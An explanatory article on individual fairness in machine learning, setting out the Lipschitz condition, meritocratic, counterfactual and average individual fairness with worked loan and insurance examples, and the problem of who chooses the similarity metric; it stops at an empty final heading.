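# Individual fairness in machine learning, and whether it is truly individual

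## What problem was individual fairness meant to solve?

Individual fairness is a family of definitions in machine learning that test how a model treats particular people. The best known, which five computer scientists proposed in 2011, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. At the time, researchers who wanted to detect discrimination mostly used group fairness definitions, which compare a statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, between groups. For example, they might check whether women and men got loans at the same rate. Individual fairness began as an objection to such comparisons, because a lender or an employer can equalize these rates and still treat people within the groups badly. Critics have since asked whether the new definitions are truly individual. The question has practical importance in insurance, where companies sell prices that they describe as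 personal.

### From features to decisions and prices

The models in question learn from records of past cases. A bank, for example, records each former borrower's features (income, years in the job, missed payments) and whether they repaid. Training fits a formula to these records, and the formula turns a new applicant's features into a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment. The simplest method would be to find the past borrowers who match the applicant on every feature and use the share who repaid as the score. If 80 out of 100 repaid, the score would be 0.8. With hundreds of features, almost nobody matches exactly, so real models rely on near matches, but their scores are still based on what other people did.

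A score becomes a decision when someone sets a cut-off. For instance, the bank lends to everyone at or above 0.7 and refuses the rest. An insurer can instead use the estimate to set a price. A driver with a 5 per cent chance of making a £4,000 claim next year has expected claims of £200, and the insurer starts from that figure when setting the price.

Scores that predict what people will do can be accurate without being right about any particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a tool that estimates a 0.7 chance that a defendant will reoffend. The tool is accurate if seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this defendant never does.

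### Three comparisons between groups

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the same bank, whose model is decent but imperfect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay a loan | 50 | 20 |
| Approved | 45 | 24 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 5 | 8 |

Statistical parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. It fails here, at 45 per cent against 24.

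Equal error rates require the model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups, among people whose true outcome is the same. The bank's decisions meet this criterion. It refuses one in five good borrowers in each group (10 of 50 in group A and 4 of 20 in group B) and lends to one in ten of the people who would default (5 of 50 in group A and 8 of 80 in group B).

Sufficiency, or calibration, runs the check from the other end: people with the same score or decision should have the same average outcome in every group. That fails too. Of the applicants whom the bank approves, 89 per cent would repay in group A and only 67 per cent in group B, so an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness when it goes to someone in group B. (In the technical literature, including the survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness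 in Machine Learning*, statistical parity is the usual form of "independence", and equal error rates go under "separation".)

More careful tuning would not fix this, because when the groups differ in how many people would repay, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both equal error rates and sufficiency. Computer scientists proved this in 2016, after a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news site ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings could be true because the first concerned error rates and the second concerned sufficiency.

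### The case against statistical parity

Individual fairness predates the COMPAS dispute and was first proposed in response only to statistical parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) was motivated by online advertising. It starts from a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, including one called "White Picket Fences". The lender Capital One then used these segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

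Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that parity has real advantages in that setting. Deleting a sensitive feature from the data rarely helps, because it can often be inferred from other features, such as a person's browsing history or list of friends. Parity avoids this problem by constraining the outcomes. If both groups receive each offer at the same rate, then knowing which offer a person received provides no information about their group.

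Dwork and colleagues object that parity is too easy to satisfy. A decision-maker who must choose a certain number of people from a protected group can deliberately choose unqualified ones, then cite their failures as a reason to stop choosing from that group. They call this the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the loan example, parity would require the bank to approve 45 people from group B. The bank could meet that requirement by refusing all 20 who would repay and lending to 45 who would default. The next year, it could cite those defaults to justify lending to nobody in group B.

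Dwork and colleagues admit that such a scheme is "senseless" as business, but they also report a milder version that requires no malice. Some firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview meet the number but take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates.

Parity can also fail in two other cases. In one, the most talented students of a minority culture go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority culture does the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent among people with a finance background can hire equal shares of both cultures and still choose the less talented members of the minority. In the other case, an advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of both groups, but picks minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who almost certainly do not. Anyone who clicks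 is then probably from the minority, even though exposure to the advertisement satisfied parity.

These cases prove that parity is not enough for fairness, but not that it is worthless, and the same paper goes on to develop ways of combining it with fair treatment of individuals. The cases also do not apply unchanged to the other group criteria. The bank's scheme would violate equal error rates, since it refuses every good borrower in group B and one in five in group A. A subtler gap remains, because equal error rates determine how many good borrowers in group B the bank may refuse (four) but not which ones, so the bank could still pick them by surname.

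### Like cases alike

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to require a model to treat any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Similarity is defined by a metric, a rule that gives each pair of people a number for how different they are in that respect. The exact requirement, called the Lipschitz condition, is that two people's treatment may differ by no more than their distance under the metric. This rules out the bank's scheme, because if the bank lends to strong applicants from group A, it must give nearly the same chances to equally strong applicants from group B and can no longer pass them over for likely defaulters.

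The rule also limits efforts to help a group. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines an employer whose model favours men and who adjusts it to even out interviews between men and women. A man who no longer gets an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Group fairness may support the adjustment, but individual fairness gives him grounds to object. For this reason, much of the technical literature has treated the two as rivals.

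Binns traces individual fairness to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a just distribution between two people as one in which their shares are in proportion to their merit. Quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal shares. The later maxim "treat like cases alike" keeps only the requirement to treat equals equally, and so does the rule in *Fairness Through Awareness*. That rule limits how differently a model may treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat different people differently. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a model that gives everyone the same chances always passes. Aristotle would object to such a model if the people differed in merit.

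Aristotle also writes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that people disagree about what merit is: supporters of democracy find it in free status, supporters of oligarchy in wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy in excellence. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle this disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the maxim therefore gave little help to critics of social inequality for most of its history, because anyone who took slaves or the poor to be inferior by nature could deny that they were like cases. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accordingly denies that similar treatment is enough to define fairness. A similarity metric has to specify which people count as alike.

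### What a person is due

The maxim can be violated only when there are at least two people to compare, but not every complaint of injustice requires a comparison. In 1974 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from non-comparative justice. Justice is comparative when what a person is due depends on how others fare or what they can claim, and non-comparative when it depends on facts about that person alone.

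The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* uses a pie to explain the difference between comparative and non-comparative justice. Normally the question is comparative, because how large a slice John should get depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and on what principle they are sharing it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, he can claim all of it because of the promise, regardless of how many other guests there are.

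The two kinds can conflict. Suppose several candidates are about equally deserving of an academic honour, but there are too few honours for all of them. If a committee honours only some, it wrongs the rest by comparison. Honouring nobody avoids that wrong but gives every candidate less than they deserve.

Some philosophers use "fairness" only for complaints about how one person is treated compared with another, and "justice" for other complaints. On that usage, a fairness test would be expected to compare people. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) defines every fairness notion, including individual ones, as a comparison. Other writers also count complaints that involve no comparison as matters of algorithmic fairness, such as that a model is inaccurate about someone or that nobody can find out how it reached its result.

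### Why insurance

In insurance, the pure premium is the part of the price that covers expected claims, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. For a driver with a 5 per cent chance of a £4,000 claim, it is £200. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses the pure premium when it tests prices for fairness.

Actuarial fairness is the principle that each customer's pure premium should equal their expected claims. A driver with expected claims of £600 therefore pays three times as much as one with expected claims of £200. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) gives the usual economic reasons for this principle, which are that low-risk customers have less reason to leave and everyone has a reason to take care.

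Solidarity is the principle that customers share costs even when their expected claims differ, so the two drivers might pay £400 each. Its defenders want to keep cover affordable for people whose risk is high through no fault of their own. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) calls this risk solidarity and distinguishes it from chance solidarity, in which people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Ordinary car insurance provides chance solidarity.

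There are two objections to the claim that individual fairness is truly individual. The comparison objection is that whether it counts a decision as fair depends on how other people are treated. The generalisation objection, which Binns argues for, is that it judges a person by features shared with others, and so as a member of a group.

Insurance is a good test of the comparison and generalisation objections because a personalised premium could fully answer the first and still be open to the second. Actuarial fairness seems non-comparative, since what a customer owes depends on that customer's expected claims, whatever the neighbours pay. But an insurer can estimate those claims only from other customers' records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) rejects actuarial fairness as a test of premiums on the ground that nobody can measure an individual's risk, and proposes sufficiency,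 a group criterion, instead.

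## What do the main definitions require?

The comparison and generalisation objections both depend on what an individual fairness test compares, which varies between tests. Some compare two applicants with each other. Others compare an applicant with the average of their neighbours, with an imagined version of the same person with a different race or sex, or with everyone at once. Computer scientists proposed most of these tests between 2011 and 2019, and work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines them.

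### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues state their requirement as one inequality, which must hold for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The d on the right is the similarity metric. Its distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and are 0 between a person and themselves. M is the decision rule. It returns a probability for each possible decision, such as 0.40 for a loan and 0.60 for a refusal, and the bank then chooses at random using those probabilities. D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. When the only decisions are yes and no, the simplest D is the difference between the two people's probabilities of a yes.

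Suppose a bank's metric is the difference between two applicants' credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Who should choose the metric is disputed.) Three people apply, and the bank considers four rules.

| Credit score | Chance under a lottery | Chance under a cut-off at 0.52 | Chance under the reversed lottery | Chance under the most profitable rule that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
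| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

The lottery passes because each pair of applicants differs as much in their chances of getting the loan as in their scores, which is the largest difference the definition allows. The gap is 0.05 for the first two applicants, and 0.40 and 0.35 for the other two pairs. The cut-off fails because the first two applicants' scores differ by only 0.05, but one is certain to get the loan and the other is certain not to, a difference of 1 in their chances.

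This is why the decisions are random. A fixed yes-or-no rule can treat two people only identically or oppositely, so under this metric any two applicants less than 1 apart must get the same answer. Rescaling the metric doesn't help much. If the applicants' scores run from weak to strong without gaps, each person must get the same answer as the next, so everyone must get the same answer. Ben-David and colleagues make the general point that when the data have no gaps, the only fixed rules that pass are constant ones. A lottery lets the chance of a yes rise gradually instead. But two people with the same 0.40 chance can still get opposite answers, because the condition applies only to their chances before the draw.

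When chances are small, the difference between them can understate a disparity. A candidate with a 2 per cent chance of an interview is twice as likely to get one as a candidate with a 1 per cent chance, yet the difference is 0.01. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a second D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of receiving the same decision. For these two candidates, it is about 0.69.

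### Finding the best rule that passes

Many rules can satisfy the same metric, and Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among them to the firm. The firm assigns a loss to each possible decision about each person, meaning how bad that decision would be for the firm, and a computer finds the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the metric. The expected loss and the constraints are both linear in the unknown chances (they never multiply one chance by another), so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

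For the three applicants, suppose that the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, and that the bank earns £480 when a customer repays and loses £520 when one defaults. It then expects to lose £20 on a loan to the first applicant, and to earn £30 on the second and £380 on the third. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for their chances, the program is:

maximise −20p₁ + 30p₂ + 380p₃, subject to |p₁ − p₂| ≤ 0.05, |p₁ − p₃| ≤ 0.40, |p₂ − p₃| ≤ 0.35, and every chance between 0 and 1

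Without the constraints, the bank would use the cut-off at 0.52 and expect a profit of £410. Under the constraints, its highest expected profit is £391, which it gets by giving the applicants chances of 0.95, 1 and 1 of receiving a loan. It nearly always lends to the first applicant, on whom it expects to lose money, because turning that person down more often would mean sometimes turning down the profitable applicant next to them. With a thousand applicants, there would be 499,500 pairs to constrain.

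The reversed lottery in the table also passes, although it gives the weakest applicant the best chance, because the gaps between the chances are the same size as before and the condition limits only their size. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives a courtroom version of the problem: a rule that releases before trial only defendants who will break the terms of their release passes whenever the opposite rule does. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) adds a limited kind of direction. Its definition counts a violation when π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α, where π(x) is x's chance of the favourable prediction and α is a tolerance. The order of the subtraction identifies x′ as the person who did worse. But the reversed lottery still passes, because the definition doesn't take into account which person deserved the better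 chance.

### Constants, tolerances and neighbours

Later papers often multiply d by a constant L. If L is 2, two people's chances can differ by up to twice their distance. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) calls a model individually fair when L is at most 1, and describes a looser version that applies the bound only within a neighbourhood around each person.

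Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a threshold form, in which two people within ε of each other must receive predictions within ε′. They present it as equivalent to the Lipschitz condition, but with fixed thresholds it is a different test. If ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.10, two applicants with identical scores could have chances of 0.40 and 0.50, which the Lipschitz condition forbids, and the applicant at 0.90 would not be compared with the others. The result depends on the radius ε. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most research focuses on improving the metric and leaves the radius vague, which makes evaluations inconsistent. An auditor who counts applicants within 0.10 as similar would fail the cut-off at 0.52, while one who uses 0.03 would pass it because no two of the three applicants would count as similar.

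*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) gives each person an unfairness score, whereas a pairwise test only identifies two people who are treated inconsistently. The score is the size of the difference between a person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, with more weight on closer ones. If every neighbouring pair within a radius τ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant c, nobody's score can exceed cτ.

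The reverse doesn't hold. An applicant with a chance of 0.45 and two equally close neighbours at 0.10 and 0.80 gets a score of 0, because the neighbours average 0.45. Someone with no neighbours also gets 0, because there is nobody to compare them with. The score also depends on who else is in the data, so adding applicants can change it even when the person's own prediction stays the same.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, restate the original condition so that it doesn't require comparing two applicants. They prove that a model satisfies it with constant L exactly when changing anyone's features by a distance of up to ρ never changes their prediction by more than Lρ. If L is 1, an auditor could take one applicant's file, raise the credit score by 0.05 and check that the chance of a loan changes by no more than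 0.05. But the proof needs the condition to hold for every possible combination of features, and Dwork and colleagues stated it for a set of real people.

None of these versions guarantees that a process made of fair steps will itself be fair. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study firms that first select a group and then score its members, in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*. A firm might divide its candidates into two teams, hire one team by tossing a coin, and later promote everyone if it hired the first team and nobody if it hired the second. Each step is fair on its own, because all candidates have the same chance of being hired and colleagues within a team always get the same result. But candidates on the first team have a 50% chance of being promoted and those on the second have none, however similar they are.

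### When similar treatment also produces statistical parity

A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition may or may not approve two groups at similar rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that this depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric. They measure that separation with the Earthmover distance. If each group is a heap of earth spread along the credit-score scale, and both heaps have the same total weight, the Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Work here is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels.

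They prove that when D is the difference in chances, the two groups' approval rates under any rule that passes differ by at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some passing rule reaches that limit, so the bound cannot be improved.

For example, if half of group B scores 0.50 and half 0.60, while half of group A scores 0.55 and half 0.65, raising every score in B by 0.05 would make the two groups' scores match. No rule that passes the individual test can then approve the groups at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. If A's scores are 0.80 and 0.90 instead, the distance between the groups is 0.30. A bank that sets each applicant's chance of approval equal to their score then passes the individual test, but its approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for group A than for group B.

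Dwork and colleagues describe how a hostile company could exploit such a gap even if the scores are accurate. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and that 90 of those 100 have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. The company shows people with high scores a good loan offer and people with low scores a worse one. It then replaces the worse offer with a message designed to drive customers away. It loses 90 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority, without ever treating two similar people differently.

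Adding parity as a second requirement can leave only rules that give everyone the same chance of seeing the good offer. Suppose that the whole minority has low scores. The company must treat majority members with low scores like the minority, and parity requires the majority as a whole to see the good offer as often as the minority does. Majority members with high scores must therefore have the same chance too.

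Dwork and colleagues resolve the conflict by keeping parity and giving up part of the individual guarantee. They match each minority member to a distribution over majority members, keeping the matches as close as possible under the metric and requiring similar minority members to have similar matches. They then solve the linear program for the majority alone, with the losses adjusted to reflect the minority too, and give each minority member the average chances of their matches. The outcome satisfies parity up to a small error, and the Lipschitz condition holds within each group. Between the groups it holds only on average, so a majority applicant may do worse than an equally strong minority applicant, like the man who lost his interview in Binns's example.

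Taturyan and colleagues find that statistical parity, like the Lipschitz condition, is a kind of stability. Parity limits how much the overall approval rate can change with the mix of groups, just as the Lipschitz condition limits how much a person's outcome can change with their features. If a bank approves 45 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B, its overall approval rate falls from 45 to 24 per cent as the applicants change from all A to all B. Under parity, the rate would not change.

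### Never favouring the weaker applicant

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) bases fairness on how applicants rank in merit instead of how similar they are. A decision-maker must never give a weaker applicant a better chance than a stronger one. Merit means the expected payoff to the decision-maker, such as the probability that an applicant repays a loan. The name "meritocratic fairness" comes from a follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016).

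The setting is a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns by trying options and sees results only for the ones it picks. In each round a lender sees one applicant from each of k populations and chooses one of them. An unknown function fⱼ turns the application xⱼ from population j into an expected payoff, and πⱼ is the algorithm's chance of choosing that applicant. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round for every two applicants i and j:

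πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ(xᵢ) > fⱼ(xⱼ)

Each applicant's chance is thus compared with those of the others in the same round, and equally good applicants must have equal chances. For the three borrowers, this reverses two of the earlier results. The cut-off at 0.52 passes, because the two people who get loans are stronger than the one who doesn't, and the reversed lottery fails. Meritocratic fairness therefore rules out the perverse rule that the Lipschitz condition permits, but it allows a tiny difference in merit to decide who gets a loan.

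A lender who knew everyone's merit could satisfy this definition without giving up any profit, since the most profitable choice is always the best applicant. A lender who is still learning which applicant is better does give up some, because it may not favour one on a hunch. The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each option, and gives equal chances to all options whose ranges overlap with that of the apparent best, directly or through a chain of other options. In the simplest case, where each option has a fixed average payoff, ordinary algorithms start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of populations. Fair ones can need a number proportional to k³, so doubling the number of populations would multiply their rounds by eight, compared with two for ordinary algorithms.

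Two people are enough to prove a violation of either the Lipschitz condition or meritocratic fairness. Ben-David and colleagues consider a notion of fairness individual if a small, fixed number of people is always enough to prove a violation. Statistical parity does not meet this criterion, because adding other applicants can always make the groups' acceptance rates equal again.

They also propose a new test that meets this standard. It requires the approved applicants to form a convex set, which means anyone who falls between approved applicants must be approved too. If a bank lends to someone with an income of £30,000 and six years in their job, and to someone with £50,000 and two years, it must also lend to someone with £40,000 and four years. With d features, d + 2 people are always enough to prove a violation. The test makes sense only if each feature counts consistently for or against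 an applicant.

### Leaving out the protected feature

The simplest definition in the family is fairness through unawareness. A model satisfies it if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as race or sex. Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, writes it as:

Pr[Ŷ | S, X] = Pr[Ŷ | X]

Here Ŷ is the prediction, S the sensitive feature and X everything else about the person. The equation requires that for people with the same X, the prediction has the same distribution whatever their S. Adding "for people with the same X" to a group criterion also gives an individual version of it, and Kamishima does this for equal error rates and sufficiency.

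Kamishima argues that this formula is compatible with the Lipschitz condition because Dwork and colleagues' metric leaves out sensitive information, but Dwork and colleagues imposed no such restriction. In their example, the employer hires the wrong minority candidates from finance because it ignores group membership, and the "awareness" in their title refers to the metric's information about who is similar. Unawareness also places no requirement on near matches. The cut-off at 0.52 passes because applicants with identical scores get identical answers. Kamishima acknowledges this limit and suggests a softer version that would cover close neighbours.

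Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a related test that changes only the sensitive entry in one person's record and checks that the prediction stays nearly the same. A model that doesn't use the sensitive entry passes automatically.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses car insurance to show what this misses. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Drivers of one race prefer red cars too, for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can see what car someone drives but not how aggressively they drive.

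As a simplified example, suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to that race. If two drivers both have an aggression of 2 and only the first belongs to that race, their likings are 3 and 2. An insurer that ignores race and prices on the liking alone unfairly charges the first driver more, although both are equally likely to crash. If it also uses race, it can subtract the extra 1 and charge both the same price.

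### The same person in another group

Kusner and colleagues' own definition asks whether the prediction would have been the same if this person had belonged to a different group. In symbols, with A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed features and U for hidden background factors, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take:

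P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means "with A set to a′". Both sides describe the same person, for whom X is x and A is a. The left side gives the predictions for that person as they are, and the right side gives the predictions if their group were different and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly.

Calculating the right side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how features affect one another. For the first driver above, the insurer infers the hidden factor from the observed features (a liking of 3, minus 1 for race, leaves an aggression of 2). It then changes the driver's race in the model. Finally, it recalculates everything race affects, which gives a liking of 2, and runs the pricing rule again. The price based on liking alone changes, so that rule fails, while the rule based on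 liking and race gives the same price and passes.

The third step makes this test different from just changing one entry in the record. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university applicant whose entrance exam score may change along with their sex, because they might have faced different barriers at school. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that without such links between features, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from ordinary individual fairness.

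A perfectly accurate prediction can also be unfair under this definition. Suppose prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and some of those members default on loans as a result. Their group is then among the causes of the default, so a model that predicts defaults without error is still counterfactually unfair. That model would satisfy meritocratic fairness, which takes the probability of repayment as merit. The most direct way for a lender to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only factors that group membership does not affect, such as the estimated aggression in the insurance case.

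That standard is too strict for some purposes. Path-specific versions, which *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) surveys, block some routes from the protected attribute to the decision and allow others. An employer might accept that sex affects a decision through years of experience, but not directly. The same paper notes that full causal models are rarely available. Researchers have responded with methods that need less causal knowledge. For measures that split a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses partial identification, which means calculating the range of values consistent with the data when the data don't determine a single value.

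*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends counterfactual fairness to models that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that under its causal model, which draws fresh random noise for the counterfactual, the requirement reduces to statistical parity among people who share the same hidden factor. The insurer would then have to give equally aggressive drivers of every race the same distribution of prices. A test that starts from a single person can thus become a comparison between groups, so it is debatable whether counterfactual fairness avoids comparing people.

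### Errors and benefits across everyone

The two remaining definitions need neither a metric nor a causal model. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) begins with an example of how equal error rates can fail. In a population split evenly into men and women and, independently, into blue and green people, a court could jail every innocent blue man and green woman but no innocent green man or blue woman. It would then jail half the innocent members of each sex and each colour, so the error rates would match across both, even though an innocent blue man would be certain to go to jail.

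A single decision about a person is either right or wrong, so it doesn't give that person a meaningful error rate. But many people face a series of similar decisions, such as the advertisements a website shows them or a city's separate school admissions. Kearns and colleagues define a person's error rate as the model's average probability of getting that person wrong across all these decisions. Given two tolerances, α and β, a system meets their definition if, for some common rate γ, at most a share β of people have error rates more than α away from γ. With γ = 0.10, α = 0.02 and β = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of people must have error rates between 8 and 12 per cent.

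This definition gives each person a guarantee that group error rates cannot, but the guarantee covers only their average error rate across decisions. One person's errors may involve trivial advertisements and another's the school they most wanted, yet the definition counts these errors equally. It also requires only that error rates be equal across people, so a system that decides every case by tossing a coin satisfies it, with an error rate of one half for everyone.

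Speicher and colleagues wanted a measure of how unfair a model is, since most definitions only say whether it passes. They borrowed one from the economics of income inequality. For a yes-or-no decision, each person receives a benefit

b = ŷ − y + 1

where y is 1 if the person deserves a yes and ŷ is 1 if they get one. People who get what they deserve have a benefit of 1, those who get an undeserved yes have 2, and those who are wrongly refused have 0. The unfairness of the model is the inequality of these benefits, which the paper measures with the generalised entropy index. In the version that its experiments use, with n people and an average benefit of μ, the index is:

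(1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

The index equals 0 when everyone has the same benefit. In the paper's example, five of ten loan applicants deserve a loan. One classifier refuses two deserving applicants and accepts two undeserving ones, and has an index of 0.2. Another makes three mistakes of each kind and has an index of 0.3.

The index is also the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The ten applicants belong to three groups, and the first classifier satisfies statistical parity because it accepts half of each. Its index is 0.2, of which only 0.025 comes from differences between the groups' average benefits. The other 0.175 comes from differences within the groups, which a comparison of averages does not measure. Speicher and colleagues prove that minimising only the between-group part can increase the within-group part enough to raise the total.

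On this index, accepting all ten applicants gives 0.056 and refusing all ten gives 0.5, although both policies make five mistakes. Accepting everyone also scores better than the first classifier, which makes only four mistakes. Wrongly accepting someone raises the average benefit, which shrinks the relative gaps, whereas wrongly refusing someone leaves them with no benefit. The calculation also assumes that the recorded outcome y is what each person deserves, an assumption that counterfactual fairness rejects.

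The definitions also differ in the information they need, which can determine whether a firm can use them. A counterfactual test requires records of race or sex. The Lipschitz condition does not, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as well suited to cases where firms lack such data or omit them for privacy.

| Definition | What it compares | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
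| Lipschitz condition | The chances of every pair of people | A similarity metric |
| Local predictive consistency | One person's prediction and the weighted average for similar people | A similarity metric, a radius and a reference population |
| Unawareness | People who match on everything except the protected feature | A list of protected features |
| Meritocratic fairness | The chances of a stronger and a weaker applicant in the same round | Each applicant's true expected payoff, which the algorithm must learn |
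| Convexity requirement | A refused applicant and the approved applicants around them | Features that count consistently for or against people |
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's predictions in the actual world and in a world where their group is different | The protected attribute and a causal model |
| Average individual fairness | Each person's error rate over many tasks and a common rate | Correct answers for the same people on many tasks |
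| Inequality index | The benefits of everyone in the population | The outcome that each person deserves |

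## Who decides which people are similar?

The Lipschitz condition takes the similarity metric as given, so whoever chooses the metric largely decides which models count as fair. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, savings and credit history, and differ only in postcode. The bank's model gives the first an 80 per cent chance of approval and the second 60 per cent, because past borrowers in the second applicant's postcode defaulted more often.

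If the metric leaves out postcode, the distance between the two applicants is 0, so the 0.20 gap in their chances violates the condition. If the metric includes the local default rate and puts them 0.25 apart, the same model satisfies it. This choice matters because lenders have used where people live as a stand-in for their race, a practice known as redlining. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, points out that the condition can miss such discrimination if the metric counts race, or something that correlates with it, as a relevant difference.

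### Experts and regulators

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision. Until anyone knew the right one, society would use the best approximation it could agree on. They also suggested borrowing from existing systems, such as one that helps doctors diagnose heart patients. Fleisher doubts that a medical system would contain the moral judgements a fairness metric needs.

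Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* that no US state or federal statute or regulation puts individual fairness into practice, so lawmakers have not supplied a similarity metric. Experts would also struggle to write one unaided, because they would have to assign a number to every pair of applicants. Researchers have therefore looked for easier questions to ask.

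### Comparisons instead of numbers

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds a metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", someone who can recognise similar cases without having to explain how. The arbiter mostly answers questions such as "Is Ann more like Bob or Carol for this job?" and only occasionally has to give a distance as a number, which is much harder to do consistently.

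The method first chooses one person as a reference point. It uses the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from that person, which takes roughly 9,000 questions for 1,000 people. The arbiter then gives numerical distances from the reference person for a few people along the sorted list, and the method fills in the rest. If Bob is 0.2 from the reference person and Carol is 0.5, they must be at least 0.3 apart, so the method records 0.3 as the distance between them.

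Their true distance could be as high as 0.7, but the method is designed to underestimate it. If a model keeps the gap in how it treats two people within an underestimate of their distance, the gap is also within the true distance, whereas an overestimate would permit unfair gaps. Underestimating can make the test too strict, however. Two people who are both 0.3 from the reference person could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 apart, but the method treats them as identical. Adding more reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

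Ilvento's main guarantees assume an arbiter who has no explicit biases, answers consistently and never changes their mind. If there are several arbiters, they must agree on everything. A relaxed version lets the arbiter make limited errors in numerical answers and call some comparisons too close to decide. Extending the metric to people the arbiter has never seen also requires assuming that an algorithm can learn from people's features who is within a given distance of the reference person.

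In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no numbers from the arbiter and allows for mistakes, which they assume are more likely when the two distances being compared are close. They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives a weight to each feature and each pair of features. They tested the method on two synthetic datasets and on real data about employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each, they trained a model to be fair under the learned metric, then measured its fairness under both the learned metric and the true one. The two measurements differed by 0.14 to 0.60 per cent.

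In these tests, the researchers drew a "true" metric at random and used it to simulate the answers instead of asking people. The synthetic tests used about 840,000 answers about 120 people. The results are good evidence that the method can recover a metric if there is one, but they are no evidence that real arbiters have such a metric in mind or that it would be practical to ask them so many questions.

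### Links and complaints

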